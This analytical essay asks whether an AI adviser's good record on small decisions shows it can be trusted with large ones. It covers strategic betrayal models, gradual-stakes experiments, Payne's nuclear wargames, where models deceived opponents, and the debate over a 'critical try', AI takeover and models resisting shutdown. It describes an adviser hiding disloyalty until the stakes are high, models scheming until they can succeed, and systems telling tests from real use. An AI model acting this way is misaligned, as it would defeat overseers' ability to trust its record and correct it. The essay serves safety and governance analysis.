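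When the stakes rise gradually, a disloyal adviser acts while there is little to lose, so good advice on the first few decisions is evidence of loyalty. A single jump can make that evidence unreliable. Suppose the stakes rise by 20% at each step and d is 0.8, so each delay reduces the adviser's expected gain by 4%. If the last step is a tenfold rise, waiting for it multiplies the expected gain by eight, which is enough to outweigh fifty of the small losses, so a disloyal adviser would give good advice through fifty small rises in order to act after the jump.

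A long wait before the stakes jump can expose a disloyal adviser, just as raising them in small steps can. If the tenfold rise is at least eleven decisions away and the stakes stay level until then, a disloyal adviser does better to betray the company now. But this exposes only an adviser that was there from the beginning, because a replacement model that arrives two decisions before the rise will wait for it.

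### Where this calculation is too simple

The calculation assumes that the company recognises a betrayal, but bad advice on a release date may look like bad luck. If results never become clear, an adviser could mislead the company several times and keep its position, so the adviser would not have to choose between a small betrayal now and a large one later.

It also treats every decision as worth something to a traitor. An AI system that wanted to shape the training of its successors would gain nothing from a badly worded usage policy, whatever its value of d. However gradually the stakes rose, it would give good advice until a decision offered what it wanted. This is probably the most serious gap for AI advisers, because nobody can list in advance what a disloyal system would want.

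The right value of d is also uncertain. Frequent replacement suggests a low value, but an AI adviser that expected its successor to share its aims would lose little by being replaced, so its d might be close to 1.

In Sobel's theory, the client considers the chance that the adviser is an enemy before acting on the advice. If the board will ignore or double-check the adviser on the top decision, an enemy has less to gain by waiting for it. But the board was building up a record so that it could rely on the adviser for that decision.

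Loyal advisers may also withhold what they know. Economists who extended Sobel's theory give the example of a competent scientist who observes something very surprising. If she reports it, her colleagues may stop taking her seriously, so she does better to establish herself with conservative findings first. An AI adviser that wanted the company to do well but also cared about its own future influence might likewise withhold an unwelcome warning on a small decision.

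### Starting small with a partner

People who suspect each other can sometimes choose how quickly the stakes grow. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* analyses two partners who do not know each other's intentions. They set the stakes together, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the most efficient arrangements, they generally start small and let the stakes grow, and it quickly becomes clear whether each partner is good or bad. Two good partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

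The reason, as on the gentle ladder, is that someone who would not benefit from long cooperation has little incentive to wait, and so cheats while the stakes are low. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, applies this to arms treaties. If one country cheated on a huge agreement made quickly, the result would be disastrous for a country that kept to it, so countries usually agree in phases, beginning with a few issues. A company consulting an adviser has less control over the pace. It can decide which questions to ask, but a rival's breakthrough could force it to make a decision a hundred times larger than the last.

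Starting small can also reveal whether a partner is competent, as distinct from loyal. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) considers firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to learn whether it could carry out a large project. An incapable supplier is likely to fail the trial, but a capable one that plans to cheat later will pass.

*Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* comes closer to the case of advice, because one party knows things that the other does not. In its experiment, principals, who rely on agents to act for them, earned more when the stakes started small than when the stakes were equal throughout. Starting smaller also gave agents a stronger incentive to protect their reputations. That incentive benefits the principal while it lasts, but in Sobel's theory it also leads a disloyal adviser to hide their disloyalty.

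### Raising the stakes in the laboratory

Maoliang Ye, Jie Zheng, Plamen Nikolov and Sam Asher tested the effect of gradually raising the stakes on people in *One Step at a Time* (2020). They recruited 256 people, mostly students, at Renmin University in Beijing and put them in 64 groups of four. In each of twelve rounds, every player received 20 points and chose whether to give a fixed number of them, the stake, to a common project. If all four gave, each got back twice the stake. If anyone did not give, those who had given lost their stake. Players could not talk, did not know the later stakes, and learned after each round only whether all four had given.

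Eighteen groups played for the full stake, normally 14 points, from the start. Another eighteen played for 2 points in the first six rounds and then jumped to 14. A third set of eighteen started at 2 points and went up by 2 each round, reaching 14 in round seven. The remaining ten groups played for the full stake throughout but received a larger fee for taking part, so the researchers could check whether having more money made players more generous.

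In round seven, when every group faced the full stake, all four players contributed in 67% of the groups whose stakes had risen gradually, compared with 33% of those whose stakes had jumped, 17% of those that had started high, and 30% of those with the larger fee. By the last round, the figure for the gradual groups had fallen to 61%, while those for the jump and high-start groups were unchanged. Over rounds seven to twelve, the gradual groups did clearly better than the high-start groups, but their lead over the jump groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

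Small differences in individual behaviour produced these large gaps. In round seven, players in the gradual groups were only about five percentage points more likely to give than players whose stakes had just jumped. But one nervous player was enough to make a group fail, and groups that failed rarely recovered.

The experiment tested coordination between people, and no player could gain by betraying the others. A player who held back while the other three gave kept 20 points, but would have ended the round with 34 by giving. The experiment therefore cannot show whether small steps expose a disloyal adviser. Its result is that small steps make people more willing to rely on one another at high stakes. That trust is good when the others deserve it, but a board that has raised the stakes slowly with a disloyal adviser may become just as confident.

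In a second stage, the researchers reshuffled the players into new groups, all at the full stake. In the first round, 86% of the players from gradual groups gave, compared with 74% of the rest. Those from gradual groups had carried their trust over to strangers who hadn't earned it. The difference disappeared by the next round, because players saw immediately when their new group failed. A company that extends its trust in one AI model to its replacement may take much longer to find out if that trust is misplaced.

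### AI systems in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, examined how AI systems behave as stakes rise. He had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne does not expect anyone to let a chatbot launch missiles, but he points out in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that such systems already advise human strategists.

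On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intended move and privately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from thirty options on an escalation ladder, an idea Payne took from the American strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave the options values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. All-out conventional war was 100, and a first nuclear strike on a military target was 450. The models saw descriptions of the options but not these values.

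Payne then compared announcements with actions. He gives a full breakdown by level only for Claude.

| Model and level of action | As announced | More aggressive | Less aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, below 200 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Claude, 200 to 500 | 27% | 70% | 3% |
| Claude, above 500 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Claude, all actions | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2, all actions | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
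| Gemini, all actions | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude usually did what it had announced when the level was low and usually went further when it was high. Its opponents could see its last five turns, including what it had announced each time, but they failed to adjust. Gemini exceeded its announcements at every level, so its opponents had less reason to trust it. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent overall, and when it departed from its announcements, it did less than it had said more often than it did more.

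Payne believes that Claude built trust in order to exploit it. Claude's own explanations offer some support for this. In one that Payne quotes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Claude wrote that its rivals probably expected continued restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

Some of the contrast may come from the scoring, however. The overall figures count an action as matching its announcement if the two are within 50 points of each other, so a leader who announces border incursions (50) and then launches strikes deep inside enemy territory (90) counts as consistent. Most options from 250 upwards are at least 100 points apart, so a match there requires the exact option announced. If the breakdown for Claude uses the same rule, it overstates how reliable Claude was at low levels. Grouping turns by the action taken adds to the effect, because an action near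 the top of the scale can exceed its announcement by more than it can fall short of it.

These players also differ from Sobel's adviser in an important way. Claude was deceiving an enemy on behalf of the state it led, as human leaders do in war, and the games did not test whether it would deceive its own side. The narrower finding that applies to AI advisers is that a model's conduct at low stakes was a poor guide to its conduct at high stakes.

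### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. GPT-5.2 was restrained in these and lost all four it played against other models. The other twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and in these it won six of eight. The median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from 175 to 900. It reached 450 or above in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of those without one. The average level of Claude's and Gemini's actions barely changed.

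GPT-5.2's opponents relied on its earlier behaviour to predict what it would do next, much the same mistake that a board might make with an adviser. For the first eighteen turns of one game, GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out. On the nineteenth of twenty turns, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on military targets, which the game's rule for random accidents turned into full nuclear war. In another game, Claude was close to victory with a turn to spare and took a threat that GPT-5.2 had not carried out as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

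A deadline removes the reason to protect a reputation or avoid risk, because there is no future left in which doing so would help. In the waiting calculation, this is the same as reaching the top rung, where d no longer matters. GPT-5.2 gave a similar reason when it was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won.

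But something other than the deadlines may have changed its behaviour. Payne used deadlines only in certain scenarios, some of which also had much higher stakes. In one, he told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would mean the end of their government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario. To isolate it, someone would have to run the same crisis with and without a deadline.

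Some restraint carried over from the calmer games. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level and an accident escalated it to full nuclear war. Claude threatened enemy cities in most of its games but never chose to attack them. Only Gemini deliberately started a full nuclear war, and it did so once. An examiner who had watched only the calmer games would have been wrong about whether GPT-5.2 would use nuclear weapons, but right that it wouldn't choose full nuclear war.

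### What the 95% means

Newspapers and websites widely quoted a 95% figure from Payne's work. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to signalling, which covers threats, alerts and demonstrations. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies it to the use of tactical nuclear weapons, in 20 of the 21 games.

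Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and also that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. Both can be true, since 20 out of 21 is 95%. But Payne counts any action at 450 or above as use, and this range includes two options, at 850 and 950, that only threaten or prepare an attack on cities. Payne also mentions three occasions on which a state made such a threat without the nuclear threshold having been crossed. The number of games in which a state fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be slightly lower than 20.

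In either sense, the figure is a share of games, not decisions. A game counted if one side took a single action at 450 or above.

### Objections and newer tests

The rules of the game favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher level gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had reached level 450. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which Payne finds alarming, but under these rules a concession usually meant losing territory. The countries were fictional, and no real person stood to lose anything.

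Payne also designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results alone. He concedes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings. skyresearch objects in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* that no humans played the same scenarios and that Payne did not vary the wording of the prompts. This unsigned blog post is polemical and miscounts some of the games, but both objections are sound. Without human players, we can't tell whether the models were more willing to use nuclear weapons than people would have been under the same rules.

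Other wargames have produced partly similar results. Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five earlier models in their own wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to start arms races, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. The tendency to escalate therefore does not depend on Payne's design, though the very high rate of nuclear use may. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, set AI players against each other in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed nations and argue that the source of such escalation is still unknown.

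Developers have since replaced all three models in Payne's game, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with their successors. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests newer models on escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents the benchmark as a way to evaluate models before officials use them to inform real decisions. Because the benchmark is a different test from Payne's, it cannot settle whether newer models would repeat the behaviour he observed. Researchers can also repeat simulated decisions with one detail changed at a time, which real crises do not allow.

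Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, tested newer models informally. In one scenario, a leader can save 1,000 of their own civilians only by destroying a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 21 when they came from a fictional country and in 27 when they were Iranian. The number of lives at stake was the same each time, which supports the objection that tests with invented countries may not predict how a model would advise on real ones. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, so even models from the same developer and generation can differ on the same decision.

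## Whether steady AI progress brings a steady series of decisions

A company that wants to raise the stakes of its decisions gradually can't set the pace alone, because progress in AI largely determines which decisions it faces and when. Many people who expect decisions whose stakes rise in manageable steps point out that AI models have improved steadily, and infer that the stakes of decisions about those models will rise steadily too.

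The best-known version of this argument comes from OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). OpenAI once expected AI to go from solving toy problems to changing the world at a single moment, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. AGI means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. If progress is discontinuous in this way, developers can only rehearse for that moment, by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects continuous progress, with the first AGI being one of a series of increasingly useful systems, so developers can learn from each system how to handle the next. It therefore practises iterative deployment, releasing successively stronger systems and using the lessons from each to make the next one safer.

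OpenAI's argument is about releasing models, but it would also apply to taking their advice, where an AI adviser needs a series of decisions with gradually rising stakes. If each model is slightly stronger than the last, the decision to release it should have slightly higher stakes. A company that consulted an adviser on every release would build up a record of its advice on increasingly important decisions, up to the release of the first AGI.

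OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. It also expects that some future models may be too risky to release in the usual way. It might then test a model only in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model has made instead of the model itself. The company would then be deciding whether it can safely run the model at all, and its record on release dates may be a poor guide to that decision.

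### What the GPT-2 release taught

OpenAI's example of its old approach is GPT-2, a language model from February 2019 that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration, later released a partial version, and some months after that released the full model. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense, and some critics suspected that withholding it was a publicity stunt.

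Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in discussions about the release, objects to this use of the example. He says nobody based the caution on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each stage, which he considers fully consistent with iterative deployment. He worries that OpenAI now treats concerns as alarmist unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he calls this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

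If Brundage is right, OpenAI turned one uncertain decision into several smaller ones by controlling how much of the model people could get, and it could have stopped after any of them. A developer can do this whether or not the technology is advancing smoothly, so people can sometimes create lower-stakes decisions themselves instead of waiting for them to arise from gradual progress.

The episode also shows how hard it is to judge even an early decision with fairly low stakes. Six years later, when GPT-2 was long obsolete, OpenAI described the delay as outsized caution, while Brundage called it good practice. An adviser's recommendation to delay would count as a mistake by OpenAI's account and a success by Brundage's.

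Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that this describes OpenAI, because some of its new systems could differ significantly from earlier ones.

### Steady progress can leave little time to learn

Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend extrapolated from past data. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, points out that continuous progress can still be extremely fast. The response gives its author's views, not MIRI's official position. OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s, with the transformation beginning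 within a few years. People could predict such a change and still be unable to manage it.

A short calculation shows what speed does to a track record. Let D be the time in which capability doubles, and let L be the time a company needs to see how a decision turned out and apply the lesson. If the critical decisions arrive once capability has grown by a factor of K, the company has time for this many rounds of learning:

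D × log₂(K) / L

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. If L is six months and capability doubles every six months, the company gets ten rounds. If capability doubles every month, it gets one round and part of a second. The two curves are equally smooth and predictable. In the faster case the company might still make a decision every week, but it would make nearly all of them before learning how the earlier ones had turned out.

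The response raises another problem with OpenAI's plan, which relies on future AI systems to help make stronger ones safe. Such a system must be capable enough to help but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where those two thresholds lie or how far apart they are, if there is a gap at all. If the gap is narrow, a company could pass through it between one model and the next.

### One critical try

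Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, gave the jump view its most influential formulation in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argues that alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims people intend, must succeed on the first critical try. That try is the first time people run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. Yudkowsky grants that developers can first gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but he argues that a sufficiently catastrophic error would leave nobody to learn from it and try again.

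He also gives reasons to expect that this information will fall short. He predicts, for example, that a system will change its outward behaviour to look better aligned than it is. If this problem appears about as early as the typical one, about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) will first appear after it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still worked on the real system.

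Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that there is one critical try, but thinks people can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before it. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses having one critical try with being unable to learn beforehand. Researchers can already study small-scale models of alignment failures, for example. Christiano also expects developers to keep training AI systems as their intelligence gradually increases, so the systems they must align will not suddenly become much more intelligent. In his view, before any AI can build some fearsome technology, earlier ones will have done something slightly less impressive.

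But Christiano's optimism is mostly about science. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late, and that this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder". Governance advisers work on the institutional problem, so his argument that scientists can learn from trial and error gives them less support than it might seem to. He also thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance, even if capability had grown gradually until then.

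### Four kinds of decisive advantage

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Joe Carlsmith, 2024) argues that having only one try is not alarming in itself. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try at not being poisoned, but poison is so unlikely that the risk doesn't matter. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by first working in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to teach them what they need. Carlsmith therefore separates whether there will be a critical try from whether people can learn enough beforehand from comparable predecessors, meaning smaller, similar cases.

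He ties the critical try to the first moment when AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What the AI systems could do | Carlsmith's view of the prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system could take over without help from other AI systems | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each system |
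| Coordination | A group could take over by working together, and is able to do so | Harder, because people will probably use some AI systems to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many systems seeking power at about the same time could disempower humans without coordinating | Harder still, because stopping them from communicating is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same could happen over a longer period | Easier than over a short period, because people have more time to notice and correct each case |

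These kinds would produce different ladders. A unilateral advantage arrives with a particular model, so one decision to train or run that model could be the critical one. A coordination advantage could build up as thousands of companies and ministries each adopt another AI system. None of them would see its decision as critical, and advice that was sound for each one could be disastrous if they all followed it. Long-term correlation leaves the most room for learning, because people could deal with one system's escape before the next occurred. Carlsmith also warns that people won't necessarily know when a critical try is happening. A company that moves an adviser up the ladder one rung at a time might therefore reach the top without realising it.

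### Whether practice counts as another attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), writing that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. In her review of the book, *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier objects that this assumes today's AI systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. She points out that AI progress has been fast but has followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's, but it has spent years in between. She concludes that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, "we’ll have more than one shot at the goal".

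*Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a reply to the review, compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have detected too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Engineers would know a great deal from earlier spaceflights, all of it relevant, but they would still have only one attempt because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. Similarly, the reply argues, developers can learn from failing to align a weak AI system, but aligning a weak system is easier. Even if a system tries to take over and fails, they still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

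The reply is right about the number of attempts. Continuous progress gives people more practice but no second chance at the final task. Collier is still right, however, that having only one attempt can't justify the book's near certainty that it will fail. The chance of success also depends on how closely the practice resembles the final task, and steady progress is some reason to expect a closer resemblance.

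### Space probes and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), mainly to show through historical cases that extensive preparation can still be insufficient. One case is NASA's Mars Observer, which was lost after eleven months of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked slowly into the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had run ground tests, could learn from earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but no test had reproduced eleven months of leakage in space.

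His second probe is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA designed to receive software updates by radio so that engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In November 1982, an update meant to improve how the lander managed its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and NASA permanently lost contact. The mistake was irreversible because it cut the radio link that engineers needed to correct it, even though anyone ranking decisions by stakes would probably have put a battery update near the bottom. A company could make the same mistake with a routine change to the software that lets staff monitor or shut down its AI systems.

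Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. French commanders expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, long enough to bring up troops, but in 1940 the Germans came through faster. They crossed the border one battalion after another, so the invasion was continuous, yet France could not study the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the next arrived.

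He also says that you can't learn whether someone is trustworthy with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten, because a thief can tell when the money is worth stealing. This is the same problem as the disloyal adviser, but the example leaves out the sums in between. A gradual enough rise through those sums could expose the thief.

### The argument becomes one about quantity

Several alignment researchers replied to Yudkowsky's post that they had never denied the critical try. One commenter said the real disagreement was over how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to dangerous ones, and that the post offers no argument that could settle this. A defender of Yudkowsky largely agreed that this was the question. Showing that some lessons carry over doesn't show that enough will, just as knowing that selling paintings brings in money doesn't tell a painter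 whether sales will cover the rent.

Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism of Yudkowsky came up in the discussion, restated his view that each level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks work with weaker systems can substantially reduce that chance. The size of the reduction depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how similar the systems are to the next ones. Nobody has measured it, just as nobody has measured the chance of transfer in the earlier formula.

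Another commenter argued that being "first" is a matter of degree. A rocket's first flight into orbit is very much a first try if no earlier rocket has left the atmosphere, while a flight to the space station in a capsule identical to ten earlier ones is hardly a first try, even with new astronauts aboard. The commenter expects the critical moments in AI to be closer to the first case, because developers change many things at once between models, and because AI systems, unlike rockets, may be able to tell a test from real use.

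The same commenter expects several critical tries, as each generation of AI builds the next. According to the commenter, AI systems in several wargames at AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told their companies' chief executives that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed to pause. The board that asked its best model whether to stop a training run faces the same decision. The commenter thinks a real company might accept a month's delay but would refuse a year's, because its competitors would overtake it.

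### Adjusting safeguards with each model

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, makes the most concrete recent case for the gradual view in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Anthropic tests its models by having an AI agent put them in tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that they could prevent by harming someone, and a separate model judges how they behaved. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Simple changes to the training data reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour to almost zero.

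Leike expects many small improvements to existing models to produce the next important step, an AI system that does alignment research as well as a person. If so, developers could also improve their safeguards in small steps. His evidence shows a series of similar decisions with fast feedback. Within about six months, Anthropic released models, measured how they misbehaved, changed their training and saw the result.

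He also says where the series might end. Researchers are still working "on easy mode", he writes, because they can read and understand what the models produce. Once models do things that people can't follow, improving them will be like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He adds that AI systems are beginning to automate AI research, which could leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly reports that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

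Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, draws a bolder conclusion from the same smoothness. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying that people can fail at alignment many times and still be OK. He bases this on more than smooth progress, arguing that new models need so much capital, and improve so slowly during training, that none will gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If so, the unilateral kind of critical try never arises. His argument does less to exclude the other three kinds, in which many systems gain power together. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects problems to be particularly likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because the range of things it could do then "expands radically".

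*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes dividing the largest step into smaller ones. Developers would first train AI agents that they can trust with research projects that take a person a year. Those agents would build successors that can be trusted with two-year projects, and so on. Each generation would have to align only a slightly more capable one, and more AI labour would be available for checking as the work got harder. Commenters object that the plan assumes the first step will succeed, since Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour.

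Replacing one leap with several smaller steps also creates more chances to fail. Suppose developers would have a 60% chance of aligning superintelligence in one leap. If they took five steps instead, and failure at any step were fatal, each step would need more than a 90% chance of success to improve on those odds, because 0.9 to the fifth power is about 0.59. The overall chance would be 77% if each step had a 95% chance of success, but only 44% if each had an 85% chance. Smaller steps therefore help only if each is much safer than the leap, or if people can recover from some of the failures.

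### Three kinds of smoothness

Much of this argument conflates three claims: that AI capability rises smoothly, that the possible loss from a bad decision does too, and that the decisions people face change gradually, each with a comparable predecessor. Evidence for the first is not by itself evidence for the other two.

Suppose a company's newest model scores 99 on some scale of capability, and its next will score 101. A model that scores 100 or more can resist shutdown by copying itself to computers the company doesn't control. If the first model misbehaves, staff can switch it off, and the company spends perhaps $10 million on repairs and retraining. Nobody can switch off the second if it misbehaves, so the loss has no obvious limit. Capability rises by 2%, in line with the trend, but the possible loss jumps. The board has to decide whether to run each model, but it can rely on trial and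 error only for the first.

Ordinary engineering also has thresholds like this. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, an online discussion of the dispute, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed after seals in a booster became too cold to hold back hot gas. A gradual drop in temperature can take a seal from holding to failing, with no stage in between.

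A real threshold for resisting shutdown would probably be blurred, because success would depend partly on luck and partly on how well the company had prepared. The table assumes that the chance of successful resistance follows a smooth S-shaped curve centred on 100, and that a misbehaving model costs $10 trillion if it resists successfully and $10 million otherwise.

| Capability | Chance that a misbehaving model resists shutdown | Average loss if it misbehaves | What the board would probably see |
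|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 in 10,000 | About $1 billion | Shutdown works |
| 95 | 1 in 100 | About $100 billion | Shutdown works |
| 100 | 1 in 2 | About $5 trillion | Either result |
| 105 | 99 in 100 | About $9.9 trillion | Shutdown fails |

The average loss now rises continuously, though it grows a hundredfold between levels 90 and 95. At both levels, however, the board would almost certainly see a shutdown succeed at a cost of $10 million, and it could not tell from that experience that the danger had grown. A narrowly defeated attempt would be a warning, and Carlsmith notes that people might learn from catching AI systems in such attempts. But a system able to judge its own chances would have reason to wait until it was likely to succeed.

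Decisions also come in larger steps than capability does. If each new model gains twelve points, the company might go from 93 to 105 without ever deciding whether to run a model at 95 or 100. But decisions can be gradual even when capability jumps. If a new training method took a model from 70 to 90 overnight, staff could almost certainly still shut the model down, so the company could give it to ten testers, then a thousand, and watch what happened, much as OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages.

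### Why a model obeyed before it had a choice

The best answer to the threshold example is that being able to take control is different from being given it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that a model that has become able to take over may still be doing the same research, under the same instructions, as its predecessor. To take over, it would have to disobey on a familiar kind of task. Its situation has changed much less than if it had been put in charge of an army and told to do whatever it thinks best. If the model at 99 followed instructions reliably, that is some reason to expect the model at 101 to follow them too.

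The strength of that reason depends on why the model at 99 obeyed. If training gave it a settled disposition to follow instructions, crossing the threshold need not change anything. But if it obeyed because disobedience would have failed, that motive disappears at 100. One participant in the discussion of the missing discontinuity argues that earlier versions may have been scheming for a long time, and that the break comes only when one of them can succeed. Researchers could try to tell the two cases apart by making a model believe that it has a real chance to take over. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that linking the model's state of mind in the laboratory to its state of mind when the chance is real requires an untested theory of how the model thinks.

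OpenAI's argument therefore holds where developers can understand what a model does and undo the results. There, steady progress tends to give decisions about training and safeguards recent, similar predecessors, provided it is slow enough for results to arrive in time. The argument does not cover the decision to run the first model that nobody could shut down, because reversibility can be lost suddenly even when capability rises smoothly. Yudkowsky's argument shows that no amount of practice makes this a task people can retry, but not that practice will teach them too little. Practice can teach too little, as in the failures he describes, or enough, as in the moon landing, but these examples don't show how similar the last safe AI system will be to the first dangerous one.

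An adviser may remain skilled past the threshold even though the company loses its ability to recover. The adviser has to interpret much the same kinds of tests and predict whether a shutdown would work, whether it is asked about running the next model at 95 or at 101. The company can check the adviser's predictions at 95, and if the adviser is honest, the results are evidence of how reliable its prediction at 101 will be. That evidence is much weaker if the adviser is the model about to cross the threshold, because until then it had little to gain from a false answer.

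## How the sizes of policy decisions are distributed

Even if AI capability rises smoothly, governments and companies may respond in jumps. Political scientists have argued for more than sixty years about whether policy changes in small steps, and they have measured the size of policy changes most thoroughly in public budgets. Their results help estimate how often a very large decision comes without an earlier one nearly as large.

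### Lindblom's case for small steps

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom described and defended how officials make policy. Textbooks recommended what he called the root method, in which officials set out their goals, examine every option and choose the best. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* summarises his objection that this takes too much time and too many resources for all but the narrowest choices. Lindblom argued that officials actually use the branch method, comparing a few options that differ slightly from current policy. His account became known as incrementalism.

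Disagreement also keeps policy changes small. Policy comes out of bargaining among many groups, which can often accept a minor adjustment without agreeing on its purpose. According to *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, an encyclopedia article, Lindblom thought that significant change, if it happened at all, came from small changes adding up over time.

*Incrementalism (or muddling through)* (Davis, 2013) notes that Lindblom also thought officials ought to work in small steps. An official who takes a small step knows from similar ones roughly what it will do, can soon check that prediction, and can usually repair a mistake. The same reasoning underlies the case for trying an AI adviser on small decisions first. If Lindblom's description were complete, every large change in policy would be the sum of many small ones, and an adviser could practise on each.

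### Why governments wait and then act all at once

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones challenged that description in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They followed US policies over periods of 40 or 50 years. Baumgartner says in a recorded talk that some had been stable for so many generations that people thought they might be immovable. One of their main cases was nuclear power, which the US government promoted for two decades with little opposition. In the 1970s critics gained influence, regulation tightened, and orders for new reactors stopped. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term they took from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that change little for long periods and then change quickly.

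They gave two main reasons for it. Political leaders can attend to only a few subjects at once, so most problems grow without anyone senior looking at them. Institutions also resist change, because a new law usually has to get past several groups that can block it. Pressure therefore builds until it overcomes the resistance, and the delay makes the response large.

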